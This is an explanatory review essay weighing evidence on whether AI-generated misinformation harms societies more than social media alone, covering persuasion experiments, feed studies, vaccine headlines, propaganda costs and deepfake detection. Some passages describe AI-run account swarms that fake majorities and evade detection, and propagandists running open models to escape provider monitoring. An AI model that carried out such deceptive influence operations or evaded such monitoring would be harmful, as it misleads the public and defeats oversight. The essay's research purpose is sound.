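# Does AI-generated misinformation disrupt societies more than social media already has? The evidence on persuasion and synthetic content

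## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it knows that it is false. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. Both are far older than the internet. Social media made them easy to spread, and generative AI has made them easy to produce. Generative AI systems create new text, images, audio or video on request. The most familiar are large language models (LLMs, or "models" for short), which learn from text and can write messages and hold conversations. The American company OpenAI brought them to a mass public when it released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that generative AI has made or substantially altered. A deepfake is a synthetic image, recording or video in which a real person appears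 to say or do something they did not.

The news site Axios, in *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023), expected falsehoods to become both more abundant and more compelling. The strongest current form of the claim goes much further. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, start with the limits of older influence operations, the organised and usually covert campaigns by which states and other groups try to shape opinion. Those campaigns relied on staff to write the posts, run the accounts and think up the variations. A "swarm" would be a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a common goal while varying what they say, adapt to responses as they come in, and work across platforms with very little supervision. One operator could run thousands of these accounts.

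Schroeder and colleagues worry less about individual lies than about fake majorities. People judge partly by what others seem to think, which is often sensible because many independent opinions are better evidence than one. But a thousand accounts run by one operator look like a thousand independent opinions. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Industrialized Deception*, describe a shift from abundant content to abundant coordination, in which computing power rather than labour limits a campaign. Schroeder and colleagues say the routes to harm they describe are conditional, and that much depends on how platforms and governments respond.

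### A chain of six links

Any version of the claim is several claims joined end to end:

1. Production: AI leads people to make more false content, or more effective false content, than they otherwise would.
2. Distribution: someone puts that content where others could come across it.
3. Exposure: people actually encounter it.
4. Belief: some of them come to believe it, or change an attitude because of it.
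5. Action: some of the believers do something they would not have done.
6. Disruption: the actions add up to something that a society would notice.

Some invented numbers show how the links combine. If 5% of a platform's million users see a false story, 4% of those believe it, and 5% of the believers act on it, then 50,000 people see it, 2,000 believe it and 100 act on it. Doubling any one of these rates doubles the number who act, but a hundredfold increase in false posts changes nothing if the same 50,000 people see the same number of them. Scattered across a national election, 100 people would almost certainly not change the result, but the same 100 may be enough for a riot if they gather outside one building on one night.

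Researchers who disagree about the size of the risk break the problem down in similar ways. Simon and Altay (2025) think the fears are exaggerated. Their *Don't Panic (Yet)* breaks the argument about AI and elections into premises: AI adds more to misinformation than to reliable information, the content reaches people and holds their attention, and it then persuades them. They regard attention as the main bottleneck. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, takes the risk more seriously. A claim meets its test for harm only if the claim is substantively false, enough people believe it to bring about a given consequence, and those people have both the means and the motive to act.

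Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, borrow a five-stage scheme from cybersecurity that runs from profiling targets to evading blame. They warn that the scheme is a way to sort interventions and not a causal model, because real campaigns run stages at the same time and return to earlier ones. The six links above are a simplification too, in at least two places. When a chatbot misleads the person talking to it, production, distribution and exposure happen at once. Trust can also fall without anyone believing a fake, because people who hear that fakes are common begin to doubt genuine footage. This doubt helps anyone whom the footage embarrasses, an advantage called the "liar's dividend".

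### What counts as disruption

"Disruption" is vague, so it needs to be tied to outcomes that researchers can measure. Four are enough: votes (who turns out, and for whom), violence (riots and attacks), health behaviour (which vaccinations and treatments people take or refuse) and trust (how much confidence people report in elections, courts, news and one another). Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues similarly require a consequence to be an objectively verifiable injury to someone's interests, which excludes mistaken beliefs and brief anger. This standard is strict, but it seems right for a question about societies. If a million people wrongly think that a minister said something foolish but carry on as before, they are misinformed, but their society has not been disrupted.

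Trust fits the standard least well, because it is an attitude and researchers mostly measure it by asking people. It still counts because losing it may have further effects. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that voters who have come to doubt their electoral commission might tolerate a postponed election or a rejected result.

People have long disagreed about how much influence media of any kind can have. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues distinguish three schools. One holds that misinformation can reshape public opinion and behaviour, another that it does little beyond leaving people with false beliefs, and a third that particular falsehoods matter for particular audiences in particular circumstances. The third position is the hardest to test, because the average effect across a country can be zero even when one town suffers serious harm.

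### Four reasons to expect worse, and the replies

People who expect AI to make misinformation worse usually argue that it will increase the quantity of content, improve its quality, tailor it to individuals, or deliver it through a new channel, conversation. The standard sceptical reply is *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023), which Simon and Altay updated in 2025.

Quantity is the simplest of the four. If a false article costs almost nothing to write, propagandists can produce millions and make accurate reporting harder to find. Simon, Altay and Mercier answer that extra supply raises consumption only if falsehoods were scarce or people wanted some they could not find. Neither was true, because false content was already free, plentiful and mostly unread. Heavy consumers have no better access to it than anyone else, but they seek it out because they distrust institutions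 or hold strong partisan loyalties. They are also easy to satisfy, since a reader who wants to see the government portrayed as corrupt will accept many different stories that do so.

This reply relies on the finding that people actually encounter little misinformation. It answers the flood scenario well but the swarm scenario less well. Demand governs what people seek out, but they can encounter a fake neighbour in a local discussion group without looking for one. The reply also may not apply everywhere. Simon and Altay allow that AI content could matter more where little other information circulates, and the evidence in the 2023 essay came mostly from wealthy democracies.

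AI can also improve the quality of misinformation by giving a lie fluent prose, scientific-looking references, or a politician's own face and voice. But sceptics point out that convincing fakes have been possible since Photoshop, and that propagandists often don't bother with them because a real photograph with a false caption works well enough. A polished post can even be less effective if it looks less authentic. Honest journalists can also use the same tools. Because misleading content is so rare compared with reliable content, Simon, Altay and Mercier estimate that its gain in appeal would have to be 20 to 100 times larger than reliable content's for AI to shift the balance between them.

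Suppose someone spends fifty minutes on reliable news for every minute on false news. If AI makes reliable news 10% more attractive, that adds five minutes. False news would have to grow by 500%, fifty times as much, to add the same five minutes. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats every minute as equal, and one false minute on the night of a riot may matter more than a month of reliable ones. Simon and Altay also argue that people will believe a shaky phone video from the BBC over a flawless one from a stranger, and that AI cannot manufacture the BBC's reputation. But AI can exploit that reputation by imitating a BBC newsreader.

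The argument from personalisation extends microtargeting, the use of personal data to decide who sees which message. Campaigns have targeted groups this way for years, but writing a separate message for each voter was too expensive until language models made it cheap. In 2023 the sceptics replied that reaching a person still costs money and that models held no direct information about their users. The second objection is now weaker. By 2025 Simon and Altay acknowledged that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini had begun to remember users' preferences, and that models could infer a good deal about people from what they write. They still hold that reaching people costs money. A personalised message has to arrive either in a chatbot's own answers, which requires the company's consent, or over existing platforms, where reaching people costs as much as before. Swarm accounts would avoid that cost by posting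 in communities without buying advertisements, but they would have to escape detection.

The real novelty of AI is conversation, because a model can answer a person's objections for as long as they care to argue, which a post can't do. The 2023 essay barely addresses this. A footnote raises the possibility of chatbots that befriend people and then feed them falsehoods, but calls it "entirely speculative". Simon and Altay did address it in 2025. They grant that models can persuade in conversation, but object that the people in the experiments were paid to take part, and doubt that many users will form close bonds with an AI. They also argue that even spouses seldom convert each other politically, so there is little reason to expect a chatbot to do better. That comparison doesn't settle much because, as they note themselves, people tend to marry someone who already agrees with them.

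The argument about scarce attention is also weaker for chatbots, because people open them by choice, with a question they want answered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million, up from 200 million a year earlier. Whether those users are exposed to deliberate misinformation depends mainly on who controls the chatbot, but it can also mislead them without anyone intending it.

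### How researchers measure persuasion

To test whether a message changes minds, researchers can use random assignment, which means letting chance decide who sees it. Otherwise, the people who saw it may have gone looking for it and been different from the rest to begin with. With enough people, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, including things nobody thought to ask about. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference. The average difference between the groups is called the persuasion effect.

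Researchers report that effect in two main units, which are easily confused. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. If support for a policy is 40% in one group and 45% in the other, the effect is 5 percentage points, or a relative increase of 12.5%. But many persuasion studies ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and call a shift on that scale "percentage points" as well. An average shift of 5 on that scale does not necessarily mean that 5% of people changed sides, because it could mean that everyone moved by 5 or that one person in twenty moved by 100.

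The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers are spread, and dividing effects by it lets us compare them across different scales. If ratings on the 0-to-100 scale have an SD of 25, a 5-point shift is 0.2 SD. If 40% of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the SD is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.49, so a 5-percentage-point rise is about 0.1 SD, half as large as the shift in ratings.

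Where the study takes place matters at least as much. In a survey experiment, researchers recruit participants, make sure they see the message, and question them, often straight afterwards. In a field experiment, people go about their lives and may never notice the message. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several reasons why persuasion may be harder outside the laboratory: getting content in front of people often costs more than making it, people encounter competing views, and changing one's mind about a real matter has consequences. Survey experiments could also understate persuasion, because they usually test a single encounter, while a campaign can go on for months.

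Field experiments therefore report an intent-to-treat effect, the effect of being assigned to a message, counting everyone whom it never reached. Say that researchers assign 1,000 people to receive a message and another 1,000 to receive nothing. The message reaches 600 of the first group and moves them by 5 points on average. The other 400 never see it and do not move. The average over all 1,000 is

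(600 × 5 + 400 × 0) ÷ 1,000 = 3 points.

Had the message reached only 20 people, the same calculation would give 0.1 points, with the message exactly as persuasive as before.

Dividing the 3-point difference between the full groups by the share reached gives the effect of seeing the message, 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 points. This works only if being assigned to the message has no effect on people who never see it. Dropping the 400 and comparing only those who saw the message with the whole of the other group could give a misleading result, because the people who saw it were not chosen by chance. They may spend more time online or care more about politics, and random assignment was meant to balance such differences between the groups. Both numbers are correct, but the 3 matters for a claim about society because it measures the effect of sending the message on the population.

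Small effects are also hard to detect. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone will produce a difference of up to about 2.2 points in either direction 95% of the time. Researchers will usually detect a true effect of 3 points, but not one of 0.1. Failing to detect an effect that small doesn't show that there is none, and such an effect can still matter in a close election.

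### Compared with what?

The claim depends on a comparison between the world with AI and the same world with social media alone. Evidence that AI-written falsehoods persuade people or do harm is not enough to establish it. If a propagandist replaces a human-written article with an AI-written one that is just as persuasive and reaches just as many readers, the propagandist saves money and society is no worse off. AI adds to the disruption only if it produces falsehoods that nobody would otherwise have made, reaches readers whom nobody would otherwise have reached, or changes minds that a human writer would have failed to change. Any benefit AI brings to accurate news and fact-checking has to be subtracted from the harm it adds.

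"More than social media already has" can also mean two things. The weaker claim is that societies with both AI and social media suffer more from misinformation than they would with social media alone. The stronger claim is that the harm AI adds is greater than all the harm that misinformation on social media was already doing. Evidence could easily support the weaker claim but fall far short of supporting the stronger one.

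Researchers cannot observe the same election both with and without generative AI. Comparing the years before 2022 with the years since does not isolate AI's effect, because wars, prices, governments and the platforms themselves changed too. An experiment can estimate a small part of that effect if, alongside a control group and a group that reads an AI's text, it includes a third group that reads the best a human could write on the same subject. The difference between the two reading groups estimates how much AI adds to the effect on belief, but not how many people would have seen either text outside the experiment.

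## How much harm has misinformation on social media done without AI?

Most of the evidence on the harm social media did without AI comes from the United States in the years before ChatGPT, and the findings differ considerably between votes, vaccination and violence.

### Changing what people see

During the 2020 presidential election, Meta worked with outside academics on experiments with consenting Facebook and Instagram users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed a random group the newest posts first, instead of the usual feed that an algorithm picks and orders for each user. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Over three months, this group spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably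 change.

In an experiment with about 23,000 people on Facebook, the same team removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*, this cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Such content made up only 2.6% of the average feed, so the cut amounted to less than one post in a hundred. Users ended up knowing less about the news, and their attitudes again did not change. A third experiment reduced posts from politically like-minded sources, which made up 50.4% of what the median user saw, compared with 14.7% for sources from the other side. This also had no measurable effect on attitudes, according to the Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*.

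Critics then pointed out that Meta had been changing the algorithm while the researchers were studying it. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) count 63 temporary emergency changes, known as "break-glass" measures, meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. These altered the control group's feed, which Guess and colleagues had compared with the chronological feed. In a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day.

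By a rough calculation, the emergency measures could account for nearly half of the algorithmic feed's advantage over the chronological one. Guess and colleagues reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed, or about 59 such posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the measures had removed 24% of the untrustworthy posts the algorithm would normally have shown, the normal figure would be 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78. The algorithm would still have shown fewer of these posts than the chronological feed, but the gap would have been about 22 rather than 41. The calculation is only a guide, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the measures did not cover the whole experiment. A surge of election falsehoods may also have hidden part of the measures' effect.

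Guess and colleagues replied, as Courthouse News reported, that their results concerned the algorithm Facebook was using at the time and that their overall conclusions stood. They have a good case on beliefs. If the measures made the control group's feed unusually clean, the two groups differed more than usual in how much untrustworthy content they saw, and their attitudes still didn't diverge. The critics have the better case on what algorithms normally do, because a company that changes its product during a study can change the result, even unintentionally.

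### Switching the algorithm on

All these experiments took something away from people who had used the platform for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both adding and removing the algorithm. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. About a quarter of the users had been on the chronological feed, so the algorithm was a new influence on those of them who were assigned to it.

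Switching the algorithm on moved participants' views to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Party loyalty did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, although that part of the experiment had three times as many people.

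The likely reason is that people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. New users of the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists, whose posts would still have appeared in a chronological feed. If so, the Meta experiments could not have detected effects the algorithm had already had. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The experiment also concerns political content in general rather than misinformation. The algorithm promoted activists and showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations, but activists' posts are not necessarily false.

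Changing a feed can also shift people's feelings about the other party, if the change targets those feelings. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser tool to reorder the feeds of 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 campaign, as described in The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. People felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale when posts with antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility were moved down the feed, and about two points colder when they were moved up.

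### Leaving altogether

A more drastic test is to take people off the platform. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. They paid the rest $25 to stay off for one week, so the groups differed for five weeks. Some people logged in anyway, so the researchers scaled up the difference between the groups to estimate the effect of leaving completely.

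Leaving Facebook made people worse at recognising real news events, by 0.098 SD. It may also have made them better at telling true stories from false ones, by 0.042 SD. They were less likely to believe, for instance, that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. For comparison, college graduates did 0.57 SD better on the same questions than people without a degree. The 0.042 SD improvement was not statistically significant under the team's threshold, which was stricter than usual because they tested many outcomes and some would appear significant by chance.

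Political effects were harder to find. Any effect on how legitimate people thought the election was amounted to at most 0.04 SD in either direction, and any effect on turnout to at most about 1.6 percentage points. The possible exception was votes for Donald Trump. Leaving Facebook seems to have reduced them by as much as if 1.3% of his voters had switched to Joe Biden, though this result also narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. If the effect were real and held for the whole electorate, it could decide a close state, but it would be the effect of everything on Facebook, not just the false content.

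Political advertisements do not seem to explain it. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, and removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for the same six weeks. They detected no effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

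### Russian accounts and the 1%

In the most notorious influence operation of the social media era, staff of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation with close links to the government, posed as Americans online before the 2016 US election. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the election campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds.

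They estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the Russian posts. Yet 1% of the users in the sample accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average user had about 4 Russian posts a day in their feed, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median user had none. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents.

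People who had received more Russian posts changed their views and votes no differently from people who had received fewer. The best estimate of the posts' combined effect was a 0.18-point fall in votes for Trump, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. That range covers only Twitter users, who were about 21% of adults. Averaged over all adults, the largest rise in the range is about 0.16 points, which would have shifted the margin between the candidates by 0.33 points if every affected voter had switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump. That is less than half of Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, and Clinton would have needed to win other states as well.

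These users were not randomly assigned to their feeds, so Eady and colleagues do not present the result as proof of causation. The study also covers only posts on Twitter, so it leaves out Facebook and the hacking and leaking of Democratic emails.

The concentration they found is typical. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites around the 2016 election, and fewer than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. It also explains why the totals in newspapers sound so alarming. Facebook said that Russian content had reached as many as 126 million Americans, but that content made up only 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds, or one item in 25,000.

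### Vaccines: exposure times persuasion

A falsehood that few people see can do only limited harm, even if it is very persuasive. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) therefore defined the impact of a piece of content as the number of people who see it multiplied by how much it changes each viewer's behaviour, and applied this method to COVID-19 vaccines.

MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes randomised survey experiments in which researchers showed people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each headline changed their intention to get vaccinated. Allen's *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (2025) puts the total number of participants at 18,725. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad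 for one's health. The researchers then used crowd ratings and a language-processing model to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 vaccine links that had circulated widely on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, and multiplied each prediction by the number of users who had viewed the link.

CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports an estimate that links flagged by fact-checkers as misinformation lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. The published totals give roughly the same result. The flagged links received 8.7 million views, and Facebook had about 233 million American users, which is 0.037 views per user. In the experiments, false claims about the vaccine lowered the intention to get vaccinated by about 1.5 percentage points, and 0.037 × 1.5 is a little under 0.06 points per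 user.

The estimate was 2.28 points, 46 times as much, for content that fact-checkers had not flagged but that still cast doubt on the vaccine. Much of it came from respectable news organisations. One *Chicago Tribune* headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting the vaccine and that health authorities were investigating. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined, so it would have done as much harm as all of them even if each view had been only a sixth as persuasive.

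These figures depend on several assumptions. Survey participants were paid to read the headlines, which Facebook users may skip, and they reported whether they intended to get vaccinated, which doesn't show whether they did. Adding up the views also assumes that the tenth alarming headline a person sees has as much effect as the first, which seems doubtful. Facebook reduced the spread of posts that fact-checkers had rated false, so the flagged links might otherwise have done more harm. The team's exploratory estimate is that, without the vaccine-sceptical content, as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated. Even a fraction of that would be by far the largest harm in this section, and most of it came from real journalists' accurate stories, which ran under misleading headlines.

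### Violence

To test whether hateful posts on social media lead to attacks, economists have looked for chance events that changed people's access to social media for reasons unrelated to violence. They use these events because researchers can't randomly assign towns to receive hateful posts.

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied 3,335 attacks on refugees in Germany. Towns with many Facebook users had more attacks than towns with few, and the gap widened in weeks when anti-refugee posts were more common on the Facebook page of the Alternative for Germany, a far-right party. Differences in the towns' size or politics are unlikely to explain the widening, because they hardly change from one week to the next. But some event in the news could have caused both the posts and the attacks, so Müller and Schwarz also looked at internet and Facebook outages,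 which cut people off from Facebook without changing the news or the town. During outages, the extra attacks in heavy-use towns largely disappeared.

*Social Media and Xenophobia* (Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, 2019) relies on a chance feature of how VKontakte, the Russian equivalent of Facebook, spread. The site's founder, Pavel Durov, had studied at St Petersburg State University, and the first users were his fellow students, who brought in their friends from home. Cities that happened to have sent more students there in Durov's years therefore ended up with more users. The study controls for how many students each city sent a few years earlier and later, which should capture its general ties to the university, so the remaining differences in student numbers were close to random.

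More VKontakte users led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalist feeling had been strong before the network existed. The effect was larger for crimes committed by groups, which suggests that the network helped people who already hated minorities to find one another. That is a harm of social media but not obviously of misinformation, since people can organise an attack without spreading false claims. The German study has the same limitation, because hateful posts aren't necessarily false.

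### A fringe, or a slow change in everyone

Budak and colleagues conclude that harm is most likely among a small minority who already hold extreme views and look for content that matches them. In one study they review, only 0.4% of YouTube's algorithmic recommendations led to extremist channels. When the far-right network Parler went offline in January 2021, its users moved to similar sites. Budak and colleagues want platforms and researchers to measure exposure at the extremes as well as for the typical user, partly because of what they call "worrying" evidence on hate crimes.

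The experiments on Facebook cannot refute this view, because they measure average effects, which can be small even when a few people change a lot. Suppose that misinformation makes 1% of users, or two million people out of 200 million, half a standard deviation (SD) more extreme and does not affect anyone else. The average then moves by 0.005 SD, but the deactivation experiment could only rule out effects on issue polarisation larger than 0.04 SD.

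The vaccine study is hard to reconcile with the view that only a fringe sees misinformation, because more than 50 million people saw the *Chicago Tribune* headline. The findings differ largely because most studies of exposure count visits to websites on a list of untrustworthy sources, and the *Tribune* is not on any such list. Exposure to misleading stories is common and widespread, even though exposure to fabricated ones seems to be rare and concentrated.

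Other critics object that experiments lasting a few weeks will miss changes that take years. Americans' hostility towards the opposing party has grown by about 0.021 SD a year since 1978. Leaving Facebook for five weeks reduced it by 0.031 SD, which is not statistically significant but, if real, would offset about eighteen months of that growth. The X experiment also suggests that some effects outlast their cause.

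Even a longer experiment would still miss some of Facebook's effects, because someone who leaves Facebook still lives among people who use it, reads newspapers that write headlines for it and votes for politicians who campaign on it. Budak and colleagues accept that social media may have made news more sensational, and that exaggerated talk of misinformation may itself reduce trust. Eady and colleagues similarly suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its main effect through the American reaction to it. These suspicions are reasonable but very hard to test, because researchers have no comparable United States without Facebook. Budak and colleagues think that questions about social media's total effect on society are "probably unanswerable".

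The American results may also be a poor guide to other countries. Most Facebook users live outside the United States, but in 2020 the company devoted only 13% of the hours it spent fighting false and misleading content to those countries. Budak and colleagues expect people there to encounter more such content, especially where the press is weak or government-controlled, but hardly anyone has measured how much.

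## How cheap has false content become, and how convincing is it?

Before generative AI, the cost of a false post was the writer's pay for the time it took to write. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates this cost from press reports on Russian operations. Writers earned about $1.41 to $9.53 an hour. The Internet Research Agency expected each writer to produce five or six tweets an hour, and a later outfit, Cyber Front Z, expected 20 to 25 comments. Dividing pay by output gives between 6 cents and $1.91 a post, and Musser's average was 44 cents.

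Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a little shorter than a word. Musser allowed 40 tokens for a short post. In 2023 OpenAI charged $0.00006 a token for text from GPT-4, then its most powerful model, so a post cost about a quarter of a cent. For a batch of a million posts, the comparison is:

- Paid writers: 1,000,000 × $0.44 = $440,000
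- GPT-4 at its 2023 price: 1,000,000 × 40 × $0.00006 = $2,400

The model's price is three years old, but a much higher or lower price would still save the operator nearly all of the writers' wages. At ten times that price, the batch would cost $24,000, about a twentieth of those wages. At a thirtieth of it, which is what OpenAI already charged for the weaker GPT-3.5, the batch would cost $80.

A bigger uncertainty is whether someone has to check the posts. Musser thought that in 2023 most operators would want a person to approve each one. If a reviewer checks drafts five times as fast as a writer could write them, each draft costs 8.8 cents for the reviewer's time and 0.24 cents for the model. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable, each usable post costs about 12 cents, or $120,000 for the million. That is a saving of 73%, close to the 67% or more that Musser found by averaging over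 thousands of combinations of assumptions.

Reviewers account for 97% of that bill, so a cheaper model would barely reduce it, while a model whose output nobody needs to check would cut it from $120,000 to $2,400. Improvements since 2023 have probably lowered the cost of propaganda mainly by reducing the need for review. Schroeder and colleagues fear AI swarms that would run without human reviewers.

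AI companies can monitor for propagandists and close their accounts, which slows them down. Musser estimated that if a company had a one-in-ten chance of catching each post, propagandists would go back to human writers. But propagandists can also download an open model and run it unmonitored. If the open model is 90% as good as the company's, monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign that would cost $4.4 million to write by hand.

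### How much of a campaign is writing?

These savings apply only to the writing. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content. A campaign that spends $200,000 of its $1 million budget on writing would save at most 20%, even if the writing became free.

The operator might spend the savings on a bigger campaign instead. If all other costs rise in proportion to the campaign's size, free writing lets the same budget pay for a campaign 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as large, where *s* is the share of the original budget spent on writing. With *s* at 20%, that is 1.25 times. The gain is limited because reaching and persuading a voter costs far more than composing the message. Even if writing took half the budget, the campaign could only double.

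This limit assumes that AI lowers no other costs. A model that also ran the accounts, replied to strangers and chose what to post next would reduce the other 80%. The limit also barely applies to an amateur with one account and no staff, because making the content may be nearly all of the work.

Skill used to be a larger part of the cost of faking pictures, voices and video than of writing false text. A convincing composite photograph required a skilled photo editor, and a fake speech required a mimic. People with neither skill can now get a usable result by typing a request, though nobody seems to have estimated the savings as carefully as Musser did for posts. The saving is large for anyone who would otherwise have made such a fake, but small for propagandists who are content to put a false caption on a real photograph.

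### Telling fakes from the real thing

In a typical detection test, half the items are fake and half are genuine, so guessing gives 50% correct. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* pools 56 papers with 86,155 participants and concludes that people do about as well as chance. Ceartas' *Measuring Deepfake Detection Accuracy* (2025) sets out the paper's results by medium:

| Medium | Fakes recognised as fake | Genuine items recognised as genuine |
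|---|---|---|
| Text | 52% | 66% |
| Images | 53% | 68% |
| Audio | 62% | 70% |
| Video | 57% | 68% |
| All | 56% | 68% |

Both columns matter, because someone who called everything genuine would score 100% in one and 0% in the other. Anyone who guesses will get two scores that add up to about 100, however much they favour one answer. The scores in the bottom row add up to 124, so people seem to do somewhat better than guessing. "At chance" here means that the studies' results vary too much to rule out chance. In an earlier version of the paper, *As good as chance*, the plausible range for fake audio ran from 38% to 83% and was based on only eight estimates.

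The pooled studies date from 2024 or earlier, and generators have improved since. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that covered text, images and voices. Accuracy again varied widely but clustered around chance.

The evidence is fairly consistent that AI-written **text** can pass for human writing. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments on news written by people and by six language models, and could not reliably tell which was which. In a study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who held five-minute conversations mistook text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for a human's 77% of the time. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to write copy for seven invented journalists and fooled editors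 at legitimate outlets into publishing some of it.

But readers who can't tell who wrote an article may still be able to tell whether it is true, and an accurate article written by a machine doesn't misinform them. Mistaking a synthetic photograph for a real one is different, because people treat photographs as evidence that something happened.

With **images**, people do little better. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people shown a mixture of real photographs and pictures generated by Midjourney were right 54% of the time, and practice hardly helped. Pavão had picked difficult cases, though, and people spent only about seven seconds on each, which may still be longer than they would spend on a picture in a feed. In *Is this real?*, some 2,200 people rated 200 faces and did no better than chance, while one detection algorithm was right about 97% of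 the time and another 79%, according to Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*. Help and training bring a modest gain. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) put average accuracy at 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve it.

Cloned voices may be the most deceptive kind of synthetic content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker 80% of the time. This test was harder than those in most of the audio studies because listeners had to decide whether a particular person was speaking, not just whether the voice was human.

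The results for **video** depend heavily on the method used to make the fake and on who appears in it. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) tested 87 people on 18 real clips and 18 synthetic ones of historical scenes, films and nature. They identified as synthetic 79% of the clips that a model had made by animating a still image, but only 43% of those it had made from a written description. They therefore took 57% of the description-based clips for real, compared with 64% of the real footage, so they could barely tell the two apart. Each method supplied only six clips, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have shifted its score a great deal.

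People did far better with fake speeches by American presidents. In one experiment in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, they correctly identified 87% of the deepfakes and 85% of the real videos, probably because they already knew how these men talk and what they would plausibly say. Better graphics would not change that. In a second experiment, viewers caught 83% of fakes with a voice actor but only 72% of those with a computer-generated voice, so the method that needed no actor also deceived more people. These videos are older than the current generators, and viewers may now catch fewer than 72%.

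In all these tests, researchers also told people to look for fakes and made half the items fake. Fakes are much rarer in an ordinary feed. If 10 posts in 1,000 were synthetic, someone who judged them all at the average rates in the table would catch five or six of the fakes and wrongly reject about 317 of the 990 genuine posts. Most people are presumably less suspicious when nobody is testing them, so they would reject fewer genuine posts but also miss more fakes.

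### Do people believe AI's version more?

AI-written fake news can pass as human work without being any more believable than fake news written by people. *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026), the largest comparison of the two, surveyed 27,227 people in 27 European countries in May and June 2025, about 1,000 in each country. Everyone read eight short news items about the war between Russia and Ukraine. Four were written by humans and four by AI, and each set had two true items and two false ones. The true stories came from established news outlets. The researchers took the false ones from known sources of misinformation or invented them along familiar lines. GPT-4o wrote the AI versions from the headlines and made a picture for each. Participants were told only afterwards which items were false and which were AI-written.

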